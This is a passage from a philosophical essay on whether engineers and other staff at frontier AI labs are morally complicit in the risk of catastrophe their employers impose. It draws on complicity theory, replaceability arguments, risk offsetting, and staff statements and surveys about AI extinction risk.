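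Stricter theories can also use one of Busby's distinctions. A sober passenger who might get drunk later has not yet contributed to any danger, and Busby calls this "more a risk of complicity than complicity in a risk". The mechanic is only at risk of complicity on Thursday evening, but he is complicit in a risk by Saturday morning.

### What the labs have already done

The difference between Thursday and Saturday matters for lab employees because it is not obvious which day their situation resembles. If the danger lies mainly in a future superintelligence, as Hubinger thinks, a defender of the employees could say that the labs have so far only tuned the car. The dangerous act would be to build or release a superintelligence without adequate safeguards, and a lab can still refuse to do that. On this view, its staff only risk becoming complicit in gambling with everyone's lives, though they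 could already be complicit in smaller wrongs, such as the break-ins of 2026.

This defence would work best for a lab that had developed its models in complete isolation, but real labs affect one another. Amodei concedes that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. If a faster race makes a catastrophe more likely, a lab that has sped it up has already raised the risk, and deciding next year to stop would not undo that. In that respect the lab is like the driver who is already on the road, and an employee whose work helped speed up the field is like the mechanic on Saturday.

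It is also unclear how much another person's later choice affects responsibility. Bazargan-Forward imagines asking a friend to commit a murder when there is a 60% chance that the friend will do it, and compares this with building a killing machine that works 60% of the time. In both cases the victim dies, and Bazargan-Forward thinks that the person who made the request or built the machine is responsible on the same basis. If that is right, someone can be responsible for imposing a risk even when the harm depends on another agent's decision. An employee who makes her lab more likely to do something reckless could therefore have imposed a risk on other people herself, before the lab has decided anything. That would be her own wrong, even if she were not the lab's accomplice.

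The answer may differ between engineers at the same lab. Suppose one wrote training code for a model the lab released last year, and the release led two rivals to bring their own plans forward. Another spent the year on a method that the lab abandoned before it influenced anyone. If speeding up the race was an unjustified risk, the first engineer contributed to something the lab has already done. The second only tried to contribute, and on Gardner's view she is not complicit in it. A third has just started work on a system that the lab will not train until spring. She is more like the mechanic on Thursday evening, who could still refuse to hand over the car.

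## What one employee contributes to a shared risk

When a footbridge collapses, investigators can trace the cause from the wreckage. If they find that a weld in the north pier failed, the people who built the south pier are not to blame. While a badly built bridge is still standing, nobody knows which weld will fail. Every bad weld adds to the danger, and the only way to measure how much is to compare the chance of a collapse with what it would have been without that weld.

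Suppose an engineer's code helped a lab speed up the race. No catastrophe has happened yet, and perhaps none ever will. Her contribution is the difference between the chance of catastrophe as things are and the chance if she had done something else. Nobody can observe either chance. The second also depends on which alternative we compare, since the next applicant might have taken her job, the job might have stayed empty, or she might have taken her skills to a rival.

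### A worked example

The figures in this example are imaginary. Suppose a lab adds one percentage point to the chance that all eight billion people die. That is 80 million expected deaths. The lab has 4,000 staff, so each person's equal share is 20,000. If Nadia, one of its engineers, had turned down her job, a replacement would have done 95% of the same work. By taking the job, she therefore adds the other 5% of her share, or 1,000 expected deaths.

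The lab will either kill nobody, which is by far the most likely result, or kill everybody, so expected deaths here measure a chance of extinction rather than the number of people who will actually die. Nadia's equal share of 20,000 expected deaths is equivalent to raising the chance of extinction by one in 400,000, and the figure of 1,000 expected deaths is equivalent to raising it by one in eight million.

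The figure of 80 million measures the lab's effect relative to a world in which it does not run the risk. With a different baseline, such as a world in which the lab closes and its rivals carry on, the figure might be zero or negative, and the staff would have no added risk to share.

The 20,000 is an average across all the lab's employees, so it is the same for the chief executive and the canteen cook. It would fall to 10,000 if the lab hired another 4,000 people to sell subscriptions, even though Nadia's work would not have changed. The one advantage of using an average is that the employees' shares add up to the total.

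The 1,000 is the more useful number for Nadia when she is deciding whether to take the job, because it measures the effect of her choice. But it depends heavily on who else applied. It drops to zero if the runner-up was as good as she is, and rises to nearly 20,000 if the runner-up was hopeless. Adding up the difference each employee makes can also give a sum below or above the total risk. If all 4,000 employees are as replaceable as Nadia, together they account for four million expected deaths, leaving the other 76 million unattributed. If the lab could train nothing without each of ten irreplaceable specialists, each would make a difference of 80 million, and the sum for those ten alone would be ten times the total.

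Neither figure is Nadia's share of responsibility, because both would be the same whether her managers had lied to her about the danger or she knew about it and didn't care. A tiny figure also doesn't show that she has done nothing wrong. One in eight million is a smaller risk than many people impose by driving, but if that excused her, 4,000 people could together impose a 1% risk of extinction and all be innocent. That excuse divides a large risk among many people, which is the same trick as dividing it into many small trips.

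### "Somebody else would do it"

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) introduces replaceability with an example of a job that does good. Sophie could become a doctor for a charity and save ten lives a week. If she turned the job down, a slightly less able doctor would take it and save nine, so her taking the job saves only one more life a week.

MacAskill then applies the same subtraction to harm. Suppose Sophie takes a job at a petrochemical company so that she can give away much of her salary. If she hadn't taken the job, another engineer would have, and the company would have emitted about as much carbon dioxide. Nobody is worse off because she took it, and the people who benefit from her donations are better off. He thinks the world's poorest people would ask her to take the job if they understood this.

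The replaceability argument is harder to make when taking a job changes who gets hurt, as it might for a trader whose speculation affects one crop instead of another. Extinction doesn't raise that problem, because the same eight billion people are at risk whoever has Nadia's job. But MacAskill is asking which careers do the most good. He does not claim that replaceable workers have no part in what their employers do, and he declines to defend working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard to raise money for charity. Someone who thinks the labs are gambling with everyone's lives may doubt that working for one is as defensible as petrochemical engineering.

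The factual side of the argument has also weakened. Todd, who founded the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, pointed out in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) that when someone turns down a skilled job, it often stays empty because there is no suitable substitute. In the same article, 80,000 Hours conceded that it had sometimes oversimplified replaceability in its early days and had used it as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs.

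The charity's guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) adds that a job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate. It also treats high salaries and fast hiring as signs that the labs are short of talent. If that shortage meant a 20% chance that Nadia's job would have stayed empty, the difference she makes would be 20% of 20,000 plus 80% of 1,000, or 4,800.

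Comparing an employee with her replacement is still incomplete, because he would have left another job to take hers. If he left a rival lab, he would have slowed that lab down until it replaced him too. If he left a safety charity, the world would have lost the work he was doing there. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor.

*An ethical defense of safer supply* describes an analysis by the philosopher Gregory Mellema that would not clear Nadia even if she could be sure that someone equally good would otherwise have done the same work. On this analysis, someone who sells a murderer his gun is complicit even if the murderer could have bought one elsewhere, and so is someone who lends a burglar tools he could have done without.

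If all 4,000 employees were perfectly replaceable, no single employee would make any difference, yet the lab would still be adding 80 million expected deaths. Replaceability therefore fails as an excuse for the employees, as it does for labs that each point to their rivals. Nadia can reasonably consider it when deciding whether to stay, but it is a poor reason to deny that she took part.

### The airmen over Dresden

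Kutz thinks people can be accomplices without making any difference. He discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which he regards as inhumane and strategically worthless. About 8,000 airmen took part, so many that the city would have burned without any one of them. Kutz still holds each man accountable, because each intended to do his part in the raid. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would extend accountability to anyone who knowingly takes part in a collective harm, whether or not they succeed in contributing to it.

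Dropping causation makes it unclear what connects the airman to the fire. When people blame someone for a fire, they normally assume that his choices help to explain why it happened. If they don't, he may have reason to feel guilty about his intentions, but it is hard to see why he should feel guilty about the fire. The philosophers Margaret Gilbert and Tracy Isaacs have both raised a related objection, that it would be absurd to blame someone for an event that never took place, however much he had meant to join in.

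The bombing of Dresden may not be a reason to give up the view that complicity requires causation. Suppose two gunmen, acting separately, shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. It would be ridiculous to conclude that neither had anything to do with his death, even though each can say that he would have died anyway. Similarly, a bomber crew helped to burn Dresden if its bombs set fire to part of the city, even though other bombs would have destroyed the same streets an hour later. A small share of an enormous harm can also be a serious harm in itself. Historians now think that up to 25,000 people died at Dresden, which is about three for every airman.

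An airman whose bombs all landed in an empty field is a better test. If responsibility requires causation, he is not responsible for the fire, though Kutz would still count him as a participant. But he added to the danger while his bombs were falling, and on the ex ante account that is enough to make him a contributor to a wrong. The same is true of Nadia if her code makes a catastrophe more likely but another team's work causes it.

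Kutz's approach is also hard to apply to AI because the labs have no common plan. Nadia and her colleagues are working on a project together, but the engineers at a rival lab are trying to beat them. The industry resembles the fishing fleets that depleted the cod off Newfoundland. No crew meant to join in destroying the fishery, and keeping one trawler in port would not have saved it. If crews were responsible only when they shared a plan or individually made a difference, nobody would be responsible for the collapse. It seems better to say that each crew helped to destroy the fishery, and that each lab's staff can help to create a danger without intending to create it together.

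### A formula for blame

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, try to say how much blame an accomplice deserves. They hold that it depends on four factors, and *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out their formula as follows:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blameworthiness of the act of complicity. The other letters stand for these factors:

- **RF, responsibility:** how voluntary the act was, whether the person knew or should have known that she was contributing, and whether she knew or should have known that what she contributed to was wrong.
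- **BF, badness:** how bad the principal's wrong is, as distinct from how much the principal is to blame for it.
- **CF, contribution:** how central her help was, how close it came to the wrong in the chain of causes, whether it was reversible, when it came, what part she had in the planning, and how she responded to the principal's plan.
- **SP, shared purpose:** how far her aims overlap with the principal's, how strongly she holds them, and how much they guide what she does.

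RF appears in both halves of the formula, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint scores zero, even though he contributed to the robbery. Someone who willingly and knowingly sells the gang a drill can still score above zero through the first half, even without wanting the bank robbed.

The formula shows which judgements someone has to make about Nadia, but it has no units, so nobody can use it to calculate that she is 3% to blame. Judging how bad the lab's wrong is becomes especially awkward when the wrong consists of imposing a risk.

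If the badness is the harm itself, BF is either eight billion deaths or nothing, and nobody can tell which until the danger is over. Lepora and Goodin suggest this reading with an example in which a scientist sells the same bomb component to two governments. One tests its bomb in the middle of the ocean, and the other uses its bomb against thousands of civilians. Lepora and Goodin say that selling to the second government is worse, other things being equal. But we know the outcomes in this example, so it doesn't help us judge a sale while both bombs are still in storage.

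Another possibility is to multiply the harm by its probability, which gives 80 million deaths and can be done today. But this risks counting the probability twice. Lepora and Goodin measure the contribution an act "made (or might make)", so CF may already reflect the chance that Nadia's help will matter. If someone reduces BF because a catastrophe has only a 1% chance, and then reduces CF because her work will matter only if there is a catastrophe, the 80 million wrongly shrinks to 800,000.

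Expected deaths also leave out why the lab is running the risk. A lab that ran a 1% risk of extinction to stop a worse danger would get the same BF as one that ran it to please its investors.

This suggests that BF should measure the badness of the risking. Lepora and Goodin say that they mean "the badness of the fact that wrong was done", and on the ex ante account the wrong done so far is running an unjustified risk. Running that risk is bad largely because of the expected death toll, but the lab's reasons for running it matter too. This reading seems to me the best of the three, although it means that BF is no longer a number anyone can look up.

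Treating the imposition of risk as the wrong also changes what counts as a shared purpose (SP). Nobody at the lab wants everyone to die, so if the wrong were the killing, SP would be zero for everyone on the staff. If the wrong is running the risk to reach superintelligence first, an engineer who badly wants her lab to win shares the purpose, but a colleague who would vote to stop tomorrow does not.

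### Lowering the risk from inside

Suppose a safety researcher at Nadia's lab finds a way to make models follow instructions more reliably. This cuts the lab's added risk by 0.1 percentage points, or eight million expected deaths. But reliable models also sell better, and the lab uses the money to train its next model sooner, which raises the risk by 0.04 percentage points, or 3.2 million expected deaths. The researcher has made a net reduction of 4.8 million expected deaths while also helping the lab to continue.

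Something like this may already have happened. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. The method has helped developers control their models and has arguably sped up the whole field.

If only the total matters, the researcher has contributed nothing to the lab's risk, because everyone is safer with her there. If her effects are counted separately, she added to one danger and removed a larger one. Porat (2016) says in *Offsetting Risks* that courts tend to count effects separately. If a careless choice adds 500 units of risk and removes 400, the law holds the injurer liable for harm that comes from the 500 and gives him no credit for the 400. Porat objects that the injurer then pays for far more risk than he created on balance.

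Whether someone deserves credit for reducing a risk seems to depend on how they do it. In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2021) ask when a risky act becomes permissible because the same person also lowers the risk. In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, Berkey (2024) retells their main example, in which a man goes boating on a river and his boat leaks 100 units of a toxin, enough to cause one expected death from cancer in the town downstream. On the same trip, he runs a machine that removes 100 units from the water. The town is no worse off, and his trip seems permissible.

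Suppose the townspeople had already paid him to take out those 100 units. He owed them that work anyway, so he cannot use it to make up for his leak. Or suppose he has no machine. His neighbour Ned is about to go out in an equally leaky boat, so he pays Ned to stay at home and goes boating himself. The river ends up with no more toxin than if Ned had gone instead, but Barry and Cullity think he still acts wrongly. They compare the river with how it would be if neither man went boating.

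Berkey thinks this is too strict in some cases. If the man could either run the machine for $100 or pay Ned $100 to stay at home, he had a permissible way to go boating whatever Ned was planning, and it seems odd that paying Ned instead should make the trip wrong. But Berkey agrees with Barry and Cullity where there is no machine, because the man would then be using Ned's bad intentions to excuse a trip that nobody should take.

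An engineer who says she took a dangerous job to keep out someone more careless is in much the same position as the man who paid off Ned. The town is better off with a boat that leaks half as much as Ned's, but residents can still ask why anyone had to go boating. Similarly, the people her work endangers may be safer with her in the job, but they can still ask why anyone had to do it. Her justification may be stronger than his, because he wanted a day on the river, while she may have taken the job entirely to protect the people at risk. Berkey notes that protecting a potential victim can justify acts that would otherwise be wrong.

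The safety researcher has a better case, since her method removes some of the danger. The lab cannot claim the same credit, because it presumably already owed the public safe models when it hired her.

Even a real reduction may not settle what a person should do. MacAskill discusses Bernard Williams's example of George, an opponent of chemical weapons who is offered a job at a factory that makes them. If George refuses, a more eager man will take the job and make more weapons. Williams thinks George still has a strong reason to refuse, because the work goes against his deepest commitments. MacAskill answers that integrity can also favour taking such a job, as when Friedrich Engels worked at a capitalist firm he found repellent so that he could pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill uses Oskar Schindler to answer a separate objection, that such jobs harm people. Schindler ran munitions factories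 for the Nazis, deliberately ran them badly, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. It is hard to believe that he should have refused to run them.

Lepora and Goodin would allow that someone like Schindler was complicit and also right. They say the same about some aid agencies that worked in the Rwandan refugee camps after the 1994 genocide. The militias that had carried out the killing ran the camps, hid behind the refugees and diverted supplies. The agencies knew that their aid strengthened the militias, but they were right to give it during a cholera epidemic. Lepora and Goodin prefer this description to saying that the agencies did nothing wrong because they meant well.

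On this view, the safety researcher is complicit because she helps the lab to continue, but she may be doing the right thing. Someone who looks only at her net effect on expected deaths would say she isn't complicit. Either way, the people at risk have little to complain about if she makes each of them safer and could not have done as much elsewhere. The practical difference is that a person who admits to being complicit has to keep asking whether the help is worth it, and in her case the answer could easily change. If faster development adds nine million expected deaths instead of 3.2 million, her work leads to a net increase of one million, and she might not be able to tell the two situations apart from inside the lab.

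### Opposed advice

80,000 Hours thinks some people could do more to reduce the danger from AI at a frontier lab than anywhere else, even if the company makes the world more dangerous overall, because labs have the strongest models and the most computing power. But it also thinks most jobs at the labs mainly speed up AI development. It considers avoiding such work a reasonable rule of thumb until somebody knows how to build the technology safely, though it allows exceptions. It advises anyone who does join to be ready to quit, keep friends outside the company and avoid depending on the salary.

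When software engineers ask Joe Rogero whether they should work at a frontier lab, he always says "No". He credits the labs with some valuable safety research, but thinks most of their safety work enables or excuses building stronger models and leaves the hard problems unsolved. He also doubts that a newcomer could steer a company against its commercial interests.

Rogero makes a good point that people who say "better me than the alternative" are assuming they will advance the technology no faster than the person they displace, but will improve its safety more. An engineer who argues this way has to be easy to replace in the harmful part of her job and hard to replace in the useful part. That is possible, but she would need some evidence beyond her own good intentions. Rogero adds that the argument also assumes she could do nothing better elsewhere, such as working on policy.

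Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, accepts much of what Rogero says about the danger but reaches a different conclusion. Carlsmith had spent years studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a funder of safety research, and was leaving for Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He thought AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself might play an important part in destroying it. He also thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that the benefits of superintelligence did not currently justify anyone building it.

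Carlsmith joined Anthropic anyway, because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. His best guess was that Anthropic does more good than harm, but he did not think his decision depended on this, provided his own work there did good. He acknowledges that someone who joins an organisation should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it is already doing, so joining a harmful one will probably do harm. But he thinks a particular job can be an exception. He also warns that imagining the world without Anthropic means imagining what all its staff would be doing instead, which is the problem of Nadia's replacement on a much larger scale.

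Carlsmith recognises that good effects would not by themselves make the job permissible. To judge whether it is, he relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows, including Hubinger, are right to do safety work at the labs. An intuition about one's friends is weak evidence, though he does not claim to have worked out the full argument. He also decided to accept company shares for now, and acknowledges that they give him a financial interest in Anthropic's success. He says that if he comes to think the job was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave. Rogero thinks pressure inside the labs can distort everything their employees think. If Rogero is right, Carlsmith may find it harder to recognise such a mistake after joining.

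## What an employee must know or intend

A ferry leaves an island with 600 passengers, although it is safe for only 400. The clerk who sold the extra tickets thought they were for a later sailing. The deckhand who cast off could see how crowded the boat was, but the owner had told her that a refit had made it safe for 700. The mate knew the boat was overloaded, but the owner had told him that the island's volcano was about to erupt. There was no refit and no eruption. The ferry gets across without an accident.

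All three helped the owner endanger 600 people, and each has an excuse. The clerk did not know that he was contributing, the deckhand did not know that there was a serious danger, and the mate did not know that the danger was unjustified. Someone at a frontier lab can also know one of these things without knowing the others. An engineer may know that her code is going into the next model but think superintelligence is science fiction. Her colleague may think superintelligence could kill everyone but that the lab is right to build it before somebody worse does.

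Presumably nobody at a lab wants human extinction, just as nobody on the ferry wanted it to sink. Critics can usually accuse an employee of recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) at most. But the law generally requires more than recklessness to hold someone liable as an accomplice. If morality does too, premise 4, that employees contribute to the labs' wrong with the required knowledge, may be false of almost everyone who works there.

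### Why the law asks for intention

In *Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that accomplices must intend to help or encourage the crime. Most American courts also require intention, though some accept knowledge. Kadish (1997), in *Reckless Complicity*, asked why recklessness is not enough when the harm comes about through another person's crime, since someone who recklessly causes a death can be guilty of manslaughter without intending any harm.

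One reason is that a reckless helper may be less culpable than the person he helps. In Kadish's example, a man who is ill in bed gives a career burglar the combination to his employer's safe so the burglar can fetch him some papers. The man knows that the burglar may come back for the cash, and the burglar does. Burglary requires an intention to steal, which the man never had, so it would be unfair to convict him of it.

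Kadish thinks this argument fails when the main crime is itself one of recklessness. Suppose a father lends his car to a son who can barely drive and loves taking risks, and the son kills someone. Discussing a similar case, the legal scholar Glanville Williams had objected that the owner was reckless in handing over his keys, whereas the crime was reckless driving. Kadish replies that accomplices never commit the criminal act themselves, just as a man who hands his friend a weapon does not strike the blow. The father knowingly took the risk that his son would drive dangerously, and his fault is the same kind as his son's. Most people would blame the father less, but Kadish thinks this justifies reducing his sentence rather than acquitting him.

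Another reason is that people would struggle to carry on their ordinary business if they had to answer for every crime they might be helping. Kadish does not think this is decisive either, because the law already punishes people who recklessly cause harm without preventing ordinary life. A taxi driver who merely suspects that his passenger is planning a crime is not reckless, because recklessness requires awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Kadish would also excuse trivial help, such as showing an arsonist how to fasten his seat belt.

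Kadish concludes that the law's main reason is an ethic of individualism, the belief that people should be free to act lawfully without worrying about the wrongs that others might commit. To show how strongly people hold this belief, he imagines a man who drives over a mountain in winter with bald tyres and bad brakes. A sudden rainstorm freezes on the road, and the man skids and kills a hitchhiker. His driving would have killed nobody without the rain, the frost and the hitchhiker, but people don't blame him any less for that. They do blame the father less because the death depended on his son's choices. Kadish infers that probability can't explain the difference. People see human choices as different from the weather, so they hold the son responsible for what he does.

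Kadish doubted that this way of thinking survived scrutiny, though he suspected that the law couldn't depart too far from it. He also did not want a general crime of reckless complicity, because he thought American law already punished too much.

A narrower rule would cover only people who recklessly enable a wrong by giving someone a means or opportunity he would otherwise lack. It would cover one of Kadish's examples, a police officer who leaves his gun in a playground in a violent neighbourhood. At a lab, the rule would apply most clearly to specialists nobody could replace. An employee whose job would otherwise have gone to an equally good applicant has helped the lab without enabling much.

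### Intending the risk without intending the harm

A lab engineer is trying to help her lab train its next model. If the training itself endangers people, she is intentionally helping with the dangerous act, unlike the man in bed, who was not trying to help with a burglary.

Kadish describes a similar case, in which the coach of a pistol team holds target practice next to a footpath that she knows people use. One of her students, who also knows this, accidentally shoots and kills a walker. The coach did not want anyone to get hurt, but Kadish thinks that if the student is guilty of manslaughter, so is she, because she intentionally helped him to do "precisely the dangerous action" that killed the walker. He contrasts her with a coach who picks a reasonably safe place, although she knows that a student has threatened a man who often goes there. The student sees the man and murders him. That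 coach took a terrible risk, but she was not trying to help with a shooting of that kind.

Now suppose that the students by the footpath fire all afternoon and miss everyone. On the ex ante account, shooting there was itself wrong. Their coach intentionally helped them do it and was reckless only about whether they would hit anyone, so even someone who thinks complicity requires intention can call her an accomplice.

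This also makes individualism a weak defence for the engineer. It protects people from answering for what others choose to do with their help. A mathematician whose published theorem turns out to help a lab may deserve that protection, but the engineer has joined the lab's project. She could still use the defence if her managers did something she had not agreed to help with, such as secretly removing the safeguards from a model she had helped to make safe.

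Intending to help with the project is not enough. If the coach had good reason to think that the footpath was closed, she would have intended the shooting without knowing that it endangered anybody. Hurd and Moore (2016), in *Untying the Gordian Knot of Mens Rea Requirements for Accomplices*, cite legal authorities who distinguish an accomplice's attitude to the conduct she helps with from her attitude to its result. This suggests that an engineer at a lab must intend to help with the training and be aware of the danger, but need not want anything bad to happen.

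She probably does not also have to know that the risk is unjustified, though this is less obvious. Hurd and Moore say that accomplices need not know that the law forbids what they are helping with, and something similar seems true in ethics. The mate on the ferry has an excuse because he was wrong about the volcano. If he had known there was no eruption but thought selling 200 extra tickets was a good enough reason to overload the boat, nobody would excuse him. Likewise, an engineer needs to know only the facts that make the lab's risk unjustified. If she knows that her lab is running a 10% risk of extinction to beat a rival to market, thinking this is acceptable does not excuse her.

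### What the staff believe

On July 28, 2026, employees of several frontier labs published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A few days later, the statement had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

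They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication also includes Coxon, Hubinger, Carlsmith, and a recruiter and a salesman at Anthropic. So some knowledge of the danger extends well beyond the research teams.

Most employees did not sign the statement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's had signed. The percentages are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. He adds that a much larger share of the best-known people signed. Not signing doesn't mean that an employee thinks AI is safe, since some may not have seen the statement in time and others may have disliked the request.

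Signing the statement shows that someone recognises a serious risk, but not how large they think it is. The statement does not mention extinction, and Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and sensible because it let people with different views sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, was less happy with it. He wrote that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, the authorities would close it immediately.

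A signature also does not show that the signer thinks the labs are acting wrongly. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed, wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive. Another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping. Pachocki went further in September, writing that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). That comes close to calling some ways of taking the risk unjustified, though he did not accuse his own company of racing at all costs.

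Surveys have also covered AI researchers more broadly, most of whom do not work at frontier labs. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with the 2024 results still to come. The 2023 round remains the usual reference point, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still uses it for comparison. Its 2,778 participants answered several differently worded questions about extinction by writing in a number of their choice. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave far higher answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

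Results like these depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports how the audience of a discussion at Harvard answered a similar question. The median answer before the discussion was between 40% and 60%, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend such events. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another complaint, that speculation about the far future distracts people from problems AI causes now, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That may be true, but it would not make the researchers' estimates wrong.

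Interviews give a better idea of how employees' beliefs change. In October 2026, New York magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the interviews, emphasises that they had known about the dangers for a long time, and that some had joined because of them. They left after losing trust in the companies. In the terms used here, they already knew that the risk was serious, and came to believe that it was unjustified. Coxon's interview describes an earlier stage. At first, his job felt much like any other mathematical research, and he thought he could leave the philosophy and strategy to others. By the time he left, he was frightened of what the next models might do. These interviews are weak evidence of what the thousands of employees who stayed believe, because they cover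 only eight people, all of whom had left.

### How far informed people disagree

Informed people disagree widely about the danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the risk from under 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It lists Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, at 46%. These people do not all mean the same thing by "doom". Amodei's estimate, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), is a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, and it includes what people and governments might do with AI. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball rejects the whole discussion and calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry itself.

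An employee who finds one expert more convincing should still give some weight to the others when she estimates the risk. Suppose she is 90% confident that the risk is 0.01%, and gives a 10% chance to its being 10%. Her overall estimate should then be about 1%, nearly all of it from the possibility she thinks unlikely. To get her estimate below 0.1%, she would have to be more than 99% sure that the 10% figure is wrong.

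An employee can reasonably be sure enough to dismiss some warnings, such as an astrologer's prediction of an earthquake. It is harder for her to be that sure when her employer's chief scientist disagrees with her. Disagreement among experts gives her good reason to be uncertain about the danger, but not to ignore it.

### Four engineers

Suppose a lab is imposing an unjustified risk of catastrophe, and four engineers do similar work on its next model, each adding slightly to the risk.

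Irene thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence will kill everyone. She also thinks that her lab has no good reason to build it, but she stays because the work is interesting and the pay is excellent. She is complicit in the risk and has no justification or excuse. If resigning meant losing her visa, she would have a partial excuse, but a weak one for helping to endanger eight billion people.

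Tom has read the main arguments, discussed them with colleagues who disagree with him, and concluded that systems like his lab's cannot become superintelligent. Since the risk is real in this example, he is wrong and his work is not justified. But if his belief is reasonable, he is excused, like the deckhand who believed in the refit. Lepora and Goodin might say that he contributes to a wrong without being to blame for it. It seems more natural to me to say he is not complicit at all, because hardly anyone would call the deckhand the ferry owner's accomplice. Tom could lose his excuse, however, if his lab's models start to improve themselves and he does not reconsider.

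Walter stays away from talks about safety because he suspects they would make it hard for him to go on working at the lab. Busby's account of complicity in risk covers deliberate ignorance, and he would not accept Walter's ignorance as a full excuse. That seems right, because Walter could not know which talks to avoid unless he already suspected that he was helping to endanger people. Carrying on despite that suspicion is reckless, so he is complicit.

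Whether he is as much to blame as Irene depends partly on what he would have done if he had gone to the talks. If he would have stayed in his job, his ignorance has spared him some discomfort but doesn't count in his favor. If he would have resigned, he is better than Irene in one respect, although by staying away he has avoided having to show it. A new recruit to whom the danger has never occurred may not be to blame at all, on Hurd's view of negligence. But the recruit is unlikely to remain unaware of the danger for long at a company whose chief executive talks publicly about catastrophe.

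Ruth takes the danger as seriously as Irene does, but she sincerely believes that her lab makes the world safer by staying ahead of careless rivals. If she were right, and her own work helped with this, she would be justified. Since the lab's risk is unjustified in this example, she is like the mate who believed in the eruption. She is excused if her belief is reasonable, but sincerity does not make it reasonable. Ruth also owns shares in her employer, so she has reason to check her conclusions with particular care.

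Much depends on what would change Ruth's mind. 不懂经 describes an interview with Jeff Wu, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. By his account, OpenAI justified building AI mainly by its enormous benefits, and Anthropic by the danger of leaving it to irresponsible competitors. If great benefits and great dangers are both reasons to hurry, nothing Ruth learns about AI will count against what her lab is doing.

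Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, called a similar problem moral debt. People at the labs told him that they would first gather power and then use it for good, but they gathered it by building the technology they feared. As long as the good is still to come, nobody can show that they have failed to do it. Ruth's belief would be more reasonable if she could say what evidence would persuade her to leave, such as evidence that her lab's releases made its rivals go faster, and if she had looked for that evidence.

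### Does honesty make it worse?

Irene sees the danger more clearly than Tom and is much more to blame. This seems to imply, oddly, that being frank about the danger makes an employee worse. When Hubinger wrote that AI might well kill everyone within a decade, he gave his critics evidence against himself. A lab whose managers told everyone not to worry, by contrast, might be full of innocent people like Tom.

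Irene is more to blame because of what she knows, not because she is honest about it. She was just as reckless the day before she told anyone what she thought. Suppose two mates on different ferries both know their boats are dangerously overloaded. One announces it over the loudspeaker before casting off, and the other keeps quiet. The announcement gives passengers a chance to get off and the harbourmaster a chance to stop the boat, so the mate who makes it behaves better. But he still should not cast off, and having warned everyone would be a poor defence if he did. It would be an even worse defence at a lab, because the people the lab endangers cannot opt out of the risk.

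Honesty about a danger can leave other people with less of an excuse. Someone who had thought in good faith that the danger was small should reconsider after hearing from Hubinger, but also gains a chance to act differently. Managers who keep their staff ignorant are to blame for the deception as well as for the risk.

Critics know what Hubinger thinks because he told them, but they can only guess what his silent colleagues think. If most of the anger falls on people who speak openly, others will keep quiet, and the public will know less about the danger. On akrolsmir's copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were already anonymous. Critics therefore have a reason to be gentler with a candid employee than with a silent one who knows just as much, though not to excuse either.

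### Condemning a gamble one thinks is safe

Newport wrote that Anthropic's staff were building what they believed to be a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping. Yet he does not share their fear of superintelligence. Can he condemn people for risking everyone's lives if he does not think those lives are in danger?

Suppose a man reads that whistling after dark has a one in ten chance of killing his neighbour. He believes it, but whistles anyway because he likes the tune. The neighbour was never in danger, but there is good reason to think badly of the man because he was willing to risk killing someone for a tune. A friend who also believed the claim and taught him the tune would be equally callous, but would not be complicit in endangering the neighbour, because nobody put the neighbour in danger.

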